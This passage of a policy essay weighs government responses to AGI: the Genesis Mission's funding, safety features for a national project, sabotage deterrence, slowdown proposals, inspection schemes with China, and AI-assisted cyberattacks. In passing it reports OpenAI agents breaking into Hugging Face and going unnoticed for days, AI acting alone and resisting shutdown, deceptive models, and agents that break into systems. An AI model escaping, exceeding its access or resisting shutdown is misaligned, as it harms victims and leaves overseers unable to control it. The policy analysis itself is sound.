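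The Genesis Mission aims to double American scientific productivity within a decade, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026). Its director, Darío Gil, has complained that people pay too much attention to the AI. "It's AI for something — for science, for engineering," he said in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. So although the mission borrows the language of a race to AGI, it is mainly a programme to use AI in research.

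Its budget is hard to pin down because the money comes from many places:

- In December 2025 the Energy Department announced $320 million for early projects, and it later offered research teams at least $293 million more, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals*.
- In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).
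- Companies have promised $2.5 billion, partly as computing time and access to their models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.
- The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in 2027. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request, FedScoop reports, and a Senate draft would cap the department's Genesis work at about $468 million.

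Some of this may come at the expense of other research. The administration proposed to cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, as Liu (2026) reports in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. That cut would be nearly as large as all federal commitments to Genesis. Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

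After a year, the results were mostly preparations for research. The Energy Department had unveiled the platform, and its laboratories had made hundreds of datasets usable by AI. About 70 organisations had joined a consortium. The department had also chosen 297 projects, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). A year is too short to tell whether they will produce important discoveries. In November Gil said a lack of money was limiting the mission's impact, even though it has been likened to the Manhattan Project.

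If agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be less than 0.02% of GDP, about a twenty-fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. The table scores Genesis and the other proposals on the same three measures as the historical programmes.

| Programme or proposal | Public spending | Legal compulsion | Central direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's project | Medium or high: trillions of dollars over several years | Medium: pressure to merge, strict controls on staff | High: one project tied to the security agencies |
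| The Commission's programme | Not stated | Low or medium: first call on AI supplies | Not stated |
| Pham's consortium | Not stated, but companies would match it | None | Low: companies run the board and still compete |
| Operation Warp Speed for AI | Depends on what the government buys | Low: priority from suppliers | Medium: one goal, competing firms |
| Genesis Mission | Low: under 0.02% of GDP | None | Medium: one department runs the platform, but many agencies choose problems |

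Only Aschenbrenner's project comes close to wartime scale.

### How to make a centralised project safer

Putting AGI development in one place would also put its mistakes there. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts about how to reduce that danger, without taking a position on whether the government should centralise development at all. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a project should keep asking how hard superintelligence is to control, and stay willing to give up the race if it cannot find a safe way to win. She then proposes seven safety features:

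1. *Early reports.* Technical staff report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangers. Staff who disagree with a decision can object through a representative who keeps them anonymous.
2. *Pauses.* Work stops when a model crosses a stated level of risk. Both technical staff and leaders can call an emergency pause, and each new stage begins only after the team has made a positive case that it is safe.
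3. *A board.* Congress gives a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model or the widening of a model's permissions.
4. *Audit and risk monitoring.* Auditors inside the project examine how it handles risk. A separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint, so that the people managing a risk are not the only ones measuring it.
5. *A geopolitics team.* It follows rival projects and writes plans for events such as a theft of weights, a military threat or an attempt by insiders to seize power.
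6. *A verification project.* Engineers develop ways to check that countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI.
7. *Rules for automated research.* The board decides what authority AI researchers may never have, and supervision increases as they speed up the work.

The reports matter because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the project uses it. It might escape during training, or a spy might steal it. The threshold for reporting a danger should therefore be well below the one for stopping work. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an alert system like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

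A fast channel helps only after someone has noticed the problem. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI's agents were loose for several days in July before the company realised. The board might also have to stop the president's most important project based on a disputed estimate, while intelligence agencies warned that China was catching up. A legal power to say no would help, but members would also need protection from dismissal and enough technical staff to check what the project told them.

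Most of these features would also be useful in private companies. A central project would need them to be run responsibly, but they are not reasons to create one.

### Would rivals sabotage the project?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a bid to monopolise superintelligence would fail because rivals would attack it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They picture the project as a desert compound full of AI chips, visible by satellite. They argue that China would have no reason to wait, because everyone would be in danger if the Americans lost control of their system, and China would be at their mercy if they kept control.

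They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival could respond to a threatening project in stages:

1. *Spying.* Intelligence agencies find out what the project is doing and where it is vulnerable.
2. *Secret sabotage.* Insiders tamper with training data or weights, or hackers quietly spoil the training so that the finished model disappoints. The precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.
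3. *Open cyberattacks.* Hackers shut down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station.
4. *Physical attacks.* Missiles or saboteurs destroy the data centre.
5. *Wider hostilities.* The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

If every government expects this, none gains by trying for a monopoly, and superintelligence arrives later. Burying a data centre would still leave it open to hackers and disloyal staff, and it would take three to five times as long to build and bring total costs to several hundred billion dollars. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, make them easier to inspect, and agree not to fortify them.

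The deterrence model depends on several conditions that may not hold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that deterrence needs clear red lines that rivals can observe, as well as the ability and will to attack. Security must also be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI, but weak enough for other governments to see the project and sabotage it.

Clear lines are hard to draw when AI improves continuously. A nuclear test is unmistakable, but METR could not measure Anthropic's speed-up precisely even with the company's help. A Chinese spy agency would know less than METR and might attack too early or too late.

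Stronger security could make the standoff more violent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), warn that if secret sabotage became impossible, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes. Aschenbrenner wants the kind of security that would rule out secret sabotage. A government that protected its project from theft this way could leave a frightened rival with no way to stop it except missile strikes.

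Supporters of a race can reply that American companies already say they are building superintelligence, and China has not bombed their data centres. This is some evidence that the standoff does not exist by default. But Chinese leaders may not believe that any company is close, and successful secret sabotage would look like an ordinary technical failure. A declared national project to dominate the world would also provoke China more than several companies selling chatbots.

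### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND object to any strategy that concentrates on one danger. Mitre told the Senate that AGI could cause five kinds of problem (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025). The table lists the five and adds how a government race would probably affect each.

| Problem | Example | Likely effect of a race |
|---|---|---|
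| Wonder weapons | A cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to strike back | Helps, if the United States wins |
| Shifts in the balance of power | AI changes whether armies can hide or how they command troops | Uncertain, because using AGI well may matter more than having it first |
| Empowered non-experts | An AI teaches an amateur to make a dangerous weapon | Mixed: better security, but more capable models to steal |
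| Artificial entities | An AI acts by itself and resists shutdown | Worse if the race leaves less time for safety work |
| Instability | A country attacks because it thinks a rival is about to win | Worse |

In an interview with RAND, Mitre said that an AGI Manhattan Project made perfect sense for someone who cared only about keeping the American lead, but that it might push China into a race and make the world less stable. He raised a similar objection to a moratorium, which would deal with rogue AI but might let another country move ahead.

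A supporter of the race could answer that the five problems are not equally serious, because if one country were about to get a weapon that could disarm all the others, that would matter more than the other four. This is a fair reply, but it requires confidence that such a weapon is possible and that speed is the best way to get it. Mitre notes that in past military revolutions, adopting a technology well usually mattered more than inventing it. He would start by keeping officials informed about the latest models and letting military cyber specialists experiment with them, which would be useful whichever problem came first.

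### Who would hold the power, and for how long?

Aschenbrenner's fear of dictators also counts against his own proposal. He warns that a ruler with superintelligence could have a robot army that never disobeyed, and so need not fear a coup or a revolt. Yet he trusts the American government partly because its generals can refuse illegal orders. That protection would weaken in the United States as well as in China if AI took over the generals' work.

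He is right that leaving superintelligence to a chief executive could be worse, because voters cannot remove one. A third option, several companies under public supervision, would leave no single person in command, but the companies might race each other and make the safety problem harder. A central project would need at least the independent board and the plan against insiders that Hastings-Woodhouse describes.

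American dominance might not last long either. Chinese models with hacking skills similar to those of Claude Mythos were in use about five months after Anthropic revealed it. If rivals copy each advance that quickly, the leader has little time to turn it into weapons, let alone a lasting advantage. Aschenbrenner would say this is why the government must stop the thefts. Secrecy would slow rivals who copy, but not those who make the same discoveries independently.

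It is also unclear what the winner would do. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the United States would need a way to use its advantage that avoided violence, left other countries independent and gave them no reason to strike first, though she admits this may be impossible. The Commission's summary describes how to start a race to AGI but includes no plan for what to do after winning it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the United States can also seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. The country could make more chips, use AI in its armed forces and protect its laboratories, all of which Hendrycks and colleagues support in some form. A rival would find these steps less threatening than a project openly meant to leave it defenceless.

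### Does this aim need wartime scale?

The need for money is the weakest reason for a government project. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took a share of the economy that would now be worth roughly what investors had committed each year to Stargate, a single private data centre programme, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. A government that matched that share would be adding to an industry that already spends several times as much.

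The US government could go further by putting all the chips under one organisation, which Berg and Ho estimated would bring computing progress forward by about a year. A year could matter in a close race, but consolidation would end the competition between companies trying different methods. If the combined project chose a bad approach, nobody would be left in the United States to show that another one worked.

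Companies most clearly lack protection against foreign spies and some outside authority over their most dangerous decisions. A government can provide both without a war economy. RAND estimates that a highly secure data centre would cost a few hundred million dollars. Faster power connections depend more on permits than on federal money. Protecting every leading company would cost more, perhaps many times more, but still far less than the trillions Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend.

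On the evidence of late 2026, therefore, keeping an American lead does not require a wartime effort. A bid for permanent dominance might, but that goal is also the one most likely to bring sabotage or war. The case for a wartime effort would be stronger if China began a crash programme and started to overtake American companies, or if American private investment collapsed while China's investment continued. Even then, the government would have to show that it could keep control of what it built, because being first to build an uncontrollable system would not be a victory.

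## Mobilising to slow or stop AI development

People who fear losing control of AI more than they fear losing to China want governments to slow its development or stop part of it. They make three different proposals, which are easy to confuse because people call all three a "slowdown".

| Proposal | What governments would do | What companies could still do | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the means to slow down later | Support work on verification and on rules for pacing | Everything they do now | Signers of "Pacing the Frontier" |
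| Slow down now | Require safety checks and waiting periods by law | Build more capable models, but less quickly | Dario Amodei |
| Ban superintelligence | Outlaw such systems and try to stop other countries from building them | Sell and use less capable AI | Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar |

A person can support one of these proposals without supporting the others. An engineer who thinks the present pace is safe may still want governments to be able to slow it. Someone who wants a ban may think a waiting period is useless.

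### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, 1,134 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller firms such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). In a later blog post, the software developer Simon Willison counted 1,324 signatures. The signatories included Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence.

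The statement's signers ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They are not calling for a slowdown yet, but want the tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Their request concerns automated AI research, so it would not affect most uses of AI.

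The signers know the technology well, and a slowdown could hurt their own employers, which gives the statement some weight. But they gave up little by signing, because the statement didn't commit those employers to anything. Some supporters already wanted more. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the petition and also called for mandatory rules.

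### Amodei's case for slowing down now

By September Amodei thought the time had come, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could pursue a goal fanatically. Amodei feared, though he did not forecast, that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

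Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first called for one. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about how to prevent such behaviour. Current models can do these things, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them would greatly reduce the danger.

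He proposed three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Outside experts work inside each frontier developer, with nearly the same access as employees, and check whether it keeps its safety promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Governments have to help, because competition law may forbid rivals to agree to slow down.
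3. *Coordination with other countries, above all China.* Governments seek whatever agreements they can verify.

Amodei described four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his plan within two days, but these endorsements commit the companies to little until someone writes down the limits and enforces them.

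### The proposed speed limit

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned the plan into five principles for an American law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describe what each would involve:

1. *Risk assessment.* Companies assess a model's dangers before they train it and before they use it internally, as well as before they sell it.
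2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed private bodies test models, and a regulator can block a dangerous one.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* The law makes them compulsory.
4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* After training a frontier model, a company waits, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using it to develop more capable ones.
5. *Pacing.* Companies have to meet set safety standards before they advance further.

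Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. It postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were due to follow. Smaller experiments continued, so the delay will set Anthropic back by somewhat less than six weeks.

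Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait may lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

The waiting period would probably delay AI by much less than the year or two Amodei had hoped to gain. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days (Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*).

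The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the last. In 60 days with the old model, a company does what would have taken 50 days with the new one, so it loses only ten days per model. At that rate, it would lose four months over about a dozen models. A longer wait would delay the company more, and so would a rule that also limited how much research the old model could do. Gould and Bostock's figures depend on a forecasting model that may be wrong, but this reasoning does not.

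Outsiders also have trouble checking what Anthropic has done. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that the company decides what counts as safety research. Anthropic had also told investors in October that it had postponed training by more than a month, so the delay was not entirely news. TechTrenches still believes the company delayed something, because Anthropic said so in a prospectus.

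Embedded evaluators could check such claims if companies gave them enough access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for letting evaluators in, but says neither has given them the full access an employee would have. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would restrain a company determined to write misleading ones.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

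A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it went far beyond human understanding. They would raise the limits as safety methods improved, and they think society should decide how high to set them.

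Companies would have to show that their safeguards were good enough each time a model was about to cross a threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). At the first threshold, they would have to show that people could still monitor what the model was doing. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve.

OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word in a text. A model that typically gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. More precisely, perplexity is (1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)) to the power 1/*n*, where *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gives to the words that actually appear.

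This measure would be a weak basis for a law. Pachocki concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare, and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI linked the recent acceleration in AI to reasoning models, so the measure could miss much of the progress that worries people. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

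OpenAI does not say who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. It says that it paused its most advanced training even though this weakened its competitive position and it did not know whether other companies had comparable standards. Its statement is therefore an argument for common rules, but it contains much less of a plan than Amodei's essay.

### The case for banning superintelligence

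Sanders and Casar think slower development is not enough. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI too powerful for people to control. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also prohibit systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

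The magazine objects that the bill would make some existing AI illegal. Any such law faces this difficulty. If it prohibits only finished superintelligence, the government may act too late to stop it, but a law that prohibits the abilities that might lead to it may also cover a program that finds security flaws for a hospital.

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody has shown how to control superintelligence, and that a failure might be impossible to reverse. A slower approach gives researchers more time but does not guarantee success. Amodei replies that he believes companies can build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that the essay does not explain why he believes this, or how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong.

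An American ban would not stop a laboratory in China, so supporters of a ban also need a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes one that the United States and China would lead. The treaty would cap how much computation developers could use to train a model, and members would track AI chips to check compliance. It would also ban research that advanced towards superintelligence or made cheating easier to hide. People could keep using current AI that is safe.

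This would be a moratorium that ends once development could proceed without the risks. The ban on research is its most intrusive part. A cap on calculations becomes less effective as scientists find ways to train equally good models with fewer of them, so the members would also have to prevent some of those discoveries. They would need to decide which ideas about computing people may work on and check what scientists write and discuss, which would be much harder than counting chips.

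### The AI Futures Project's four plans

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, sorts the possible ways of developing AGI into four plans. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the group's blog, defines them by who is in charge and how they gain time for safety research:

| Plan | Who leads | How it gains time |
|---|---|---|
| A | The United States and China, by agreement | Both slow down and check on each other |
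| B | The US government | It builds a lead of at least a year, then spends that lead on safety research, and may sabotage rivals |
| C | One or more fairly cautious companies | They gather computing power, get ahead and then slow down |
| D | Companies racing each other | It gains almost none, though a few employees work on safety |

Aschenbrenner's national project is close to plan B. Marsh mainly objects that such a race has no good ending. The United States could impose its will on China, hand power to AI systems it might not control, or provoke a war. It could also negotiate later, but after years of secret chip production, each side would find it harder to trust the other's count of its chips.

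Marsh judges, without a calculation, that plan A would at least halve the risk of an AI takeover or a human dictatorship compared with plan B, and that plans C and D are worse still. Marsh also thinks plan A is the least likely of the four.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario of how the plan might go. *AI 2040* stresses that the scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, an agreement between the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI companies keep training better models until the mid-2030s, under a ceiling that both countries raise together. The companies then stop when their models are about as capable as the most brilliant people, and spend the following years using those models to work out how to control stronger ones.

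### What plan A would require

The United States and China would each have to assume that the other wanted to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how they could still reach an agreement:

1. *Find the chips.* Each country compiles a registry of AI chips, recording where each one is and who owns it. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city, and sales records can help to trace smaller groups of chips.
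2. *Control the supply.* Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, among them Nvidia and Huawei, and only a few factories make them. The two governments order all of these firms to sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors check the deliveries.
3. *Move the chips.* Owners transfer them to licensed data centres that inspectors from the other country can enter.
4. *Monitor their use.* Equipment in each data centre shows both governments whether anyone is training a forbidden model.

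Marsh would start smaller, with an agreement to share information about AI progress and inspect each other's largest data centres. The United States could begin its own registry without China. Marsh thinks intelligence agencies could find most of the world's large data centres, and that the Defense Production Act probably lets the government demand records from American owners.

Marsh also wants a way to make a data centre "inference-only", so that it could run approved models but not train new ones. AI companies could then keep serving customers during a pause. If the only way to stop training were to unplug the chips, they would lose most of their income and fight the agreement. Converting the data centres would take a few thousand trained installers and auditors.

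Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares a chip registry to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies have to register and accept inspections, but most people notice little of this. The comparison works as long as dangerous AI needs a huge data centre, but it would be weaker if better chips and methods let a university, and eventually a household, train a dangerous model.

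### Could a country cheat without being caught?

Some of the tools for checking an agreement exist already, while others are still ideas:

| What inspectors need to know | Possible tool | State of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Satellite images, heat and electricity use | Exists |
| How many chips a known site holds | Inspection in person | Could start at once, if the owner lets inspectors in |
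| Where a chip has gone since its sale | A device on the chip that reports its location | Needs secure hardware that each side trusts |
| Whether a data centre is training a model | Monitoring equipment, or a system that permits only inference | One to two years away, by Alexander's account |
| How fast AI is improving itself | None agreed | Does not exist |
| Whether a small group is doing forbidden research | Informants and ordinary spying | Unreliable |

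The comparison of inspections with on-chip devices comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also finds workable ways to verify some agreements, and thinks research now would make later agreements cheaper and less of a threat to military secrets. Harack is more pessimistic about detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, because armed forces would resist the inspections.

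The New Indian Express doubts that anyone could verify Amodei's speed limit. Amodei compares it to the SALT agreements of the Cold War, which capped the numbers of American and Soviet missiles. Satellites could be used to count missile silos, but they cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering users' questions. The nuclear powers faced a similar problem in 1963, and left underground tests out of their test ban because they could not detect them from a distance. The ban covered only tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect.

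That history is a reason to limit things that inspectors can count. A cap on the number of chips used for training would be much easier to check than a limit on the rate of self-improvement. Inspectors inside a data centre could also learn far more than a satellite can. But they would still miss some breakthroughs in method, which might let a country do more with the chips it was allowed.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate at least 98.5% of each other's existing chips. If a country had four million AI chips, that would leave up to 60,000 hidden, more than OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. The group calculates that a secret project with that many chips would need more than ten years to achieve a decisive advantage. The agreement would be safe for a shorter time if the governments missed five times as many chips, or if the secret project found much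 better methods.

No inspection system would catch all cheating, so a sensible agreement would assume some and would end or change before it could give anyone a decisive lead. That is possible for a pause of a few years but much harder for a permanent ban, because hidden chips and better methods could accumulate indefinitely.

### Would China overtake the United States?

The Trump administration's main objection to slowing down is that China would not. "Whoever wins AI wins," Trump said on 14 September, two days after Amodei's first essay. He blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter.

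Amodei shares part of this fear. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their large advantage in computing power. He therefore wants the United States to slow its own companies while restricting chip sales to China, preventing model theft and stopping Chinese companies from "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers.

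On these terms, it looks as though the United States could slow down modestly and keep its lead. The Institute for Progress put that lead at about eight months. If Gould and Bostock are right, a 60-day waiting period would cut it by about half by the time superintelligence arrived. The loss might be smaller, because Chinese companies that copy American models would have less to copy. A unilateral one-year pause would probably eliminate the lead.

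But the combination may make an agreement harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook" for holding China back. Chinese leaders could reasonably ask why they should slow down alongside a country that is trying to widen its lead over them.

The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models this problem as a game between two countries. Both countries may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but not trust each other, or the leader may pause while the other races to catch up. The outcome depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be, and whether the prize exists at all. In the model, greater fear of a catastrophe makes the follower stop racing, but cutting its chip supply does not. Statements like Trump's also make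 agreement less likely by encouraging both countries to believe that the winner will take everything.

This is only a model, and Marsh gives a reason why China might agree anyway. If Chinese leaders think they are losing the race, they are better off with an agreement that keeps the two countries level than with defeat. The same reasoning makes the agreement less attractive to an American president who expects to win. To sign it, that president would have to believe that the United States could win the race and still lose control of AI.

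Diplomacy had made a small start by autumn 2026. In his second essay, Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline does much less than an inspection agreement would, but it shows that the two governments can agree on something.

### Would the rules protect the companies that ask for them?

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a Paris summit that when a large, established company asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the public or the company would benefit. Trump made a similar point in September 2026, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

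David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, has made the charge more specific, saying Anthropic's lobbyists want the law to cover any model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, so the lower threshold would also cover small firms. Sacks adds that a startup adapting someone else's open-weight model that meets the threshold might have to obey all the rules.

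If Sacks is right about the lobbying, this is a good objection to the threshold. Congress could answer it by setting a higher threshold or exempting firms that only adapt existing models. The waiting period would mainly affect the leading companies, because it applies to new frontier models. Audits and reports are more likely than the waiting period to protect large companies, which can spread the cost over many more customers.

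Amodei also thinks that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying a federal law should not shield a company from lawsuits, though a company seeking protection might want the opposite on both points.

Some critics share Trump's suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the companies police themselves. Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. A company's interest in a rule is a good reason for others to write it, but does not show that there should be no rule.

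### What would delay cost?

Amodei sees harm in delaying AI because he believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. People would also lose income if the delay postponed economic growth.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, as an example, that advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths. Delaying it by a year would then lead to six million deaths that it would have prevented. The delay would still save lives overall if it cut the chance of a disaster that killed all eight billion people by more than 0.075 percentage points. For a disaster that killed 80 million people, the delay would have to cut the chance by more than 7.5 percentage points.

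A permanent ban is much harder to justify, because more lives would be lost the longer it lasted. On the same assumptions, a century without superintelligence would mean 600 million additional deaths, and the ban would have to lower the chance of extinction by 7.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. Fewer people would die if less capable AI could find most of the cures. Plan A relies on the same hope, since it would give people AI as capable as the best scientists during the 2030s.

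Delay is also dangerous. Alexander points out that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could strike while the world waited for AI that might have helped prevent it. Agreements can also break down. The United States and Russia limited their nuclear arsenals for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last treaty in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Alexander concludes that a delay of a decade or two might be best, but that a delay of centuries would be too long.

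### Little money, but heavy compulsion and diplomacy

None of the three proposals needs a war economy. If plan A employed 5,000 installers and auditors at $300,000 each, they would cost $1.5 billion a year, about an eightieth of a Manhattan Project. Monitoring equipment and extra intelligence work would add to this, but even ten times as much would be small by wartime standards.

Most of the cost would fall on private investors. The five largest technology companies alone were investing 2.3% of GDP in 2026, partly because they expected better models. A sudden ban could leave them with debts and unfinished data centres. It could also hurt builders and chipmakers. If the government compensated them, the public cost could also become large.

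| Proposal | Public spending | Legal compulsion | Central direction | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier | Low | None | Low: many groups develop tools | Joint research |
| Amodei's law | Low | Low: rules for frontier developers | Medium: a regulator sets limits, firms compete | None at first, then talks with China |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Low, unless it compensates firms | Medium: outlaws a type of product | Medium: a new department enforces the ban | Needs a treaty to work abroad |
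| Plan A | Low | Medium, possibly high later | High: two governments control chips and set the ceiling | Very heavy: mutual inspection by rivals |

Plan A would require companies to have a licence to buy advanced AI chips, much as the War Production Board controlled who received metals, but its orders would apply to one industry rather than the whole economy. The diplomacy might be harder than anything the Board attempted, because no wartime agency had to let inspectors from the country it most feared into its most valuable factories.

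Money could help develop monitoring equipment faster, but it could not make China sign an agreement. The most useful early steps are therefore a chip registry, trial inspections and talks about a limited deal, all of which the government can start without having decided on a slowdown. A legal waiting period is ordinary regulation. A permanent ban could eventually require more compulsion than any of the other options. Governments would have to inspect ever smaller computers as the computing power needed for a dangerous model fell, and their inspection powers would have no end date.

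## Mobilising against AI attacks and economic disruption

Governments can also use their money and authority to make their countries more resilient, meaning better able to absorb and recover from AI-driven attacks or disruption. Resilience is useful whoever builds AGI and however fast they build it. A hospital with offline copies of its records can recover from an attack whether the attackers used an American or a Chinese model. People who want to race to AGI and people who want to ban it can both support this aim.

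Slowing AI development would not remove the need for resilience, because criminals already have capable open-weight models. Resilience would help against criminals, hostile states and agents like those that broke into Hugging Face in July, but a superintelligence that people could not control might get around every defence they had prepared.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Criminals and spies now use "agentic offensive frameworks", which let AI agents do most of the work of attacking computers. Security specialists use the same tools, with an organisation's permission, to find weaknesses in its computers. Attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models or illegally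 resold access to commercial ones.

The attackers need little skill. Johnson describes a case in which someone chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database.

American agencies issued similar warnings:

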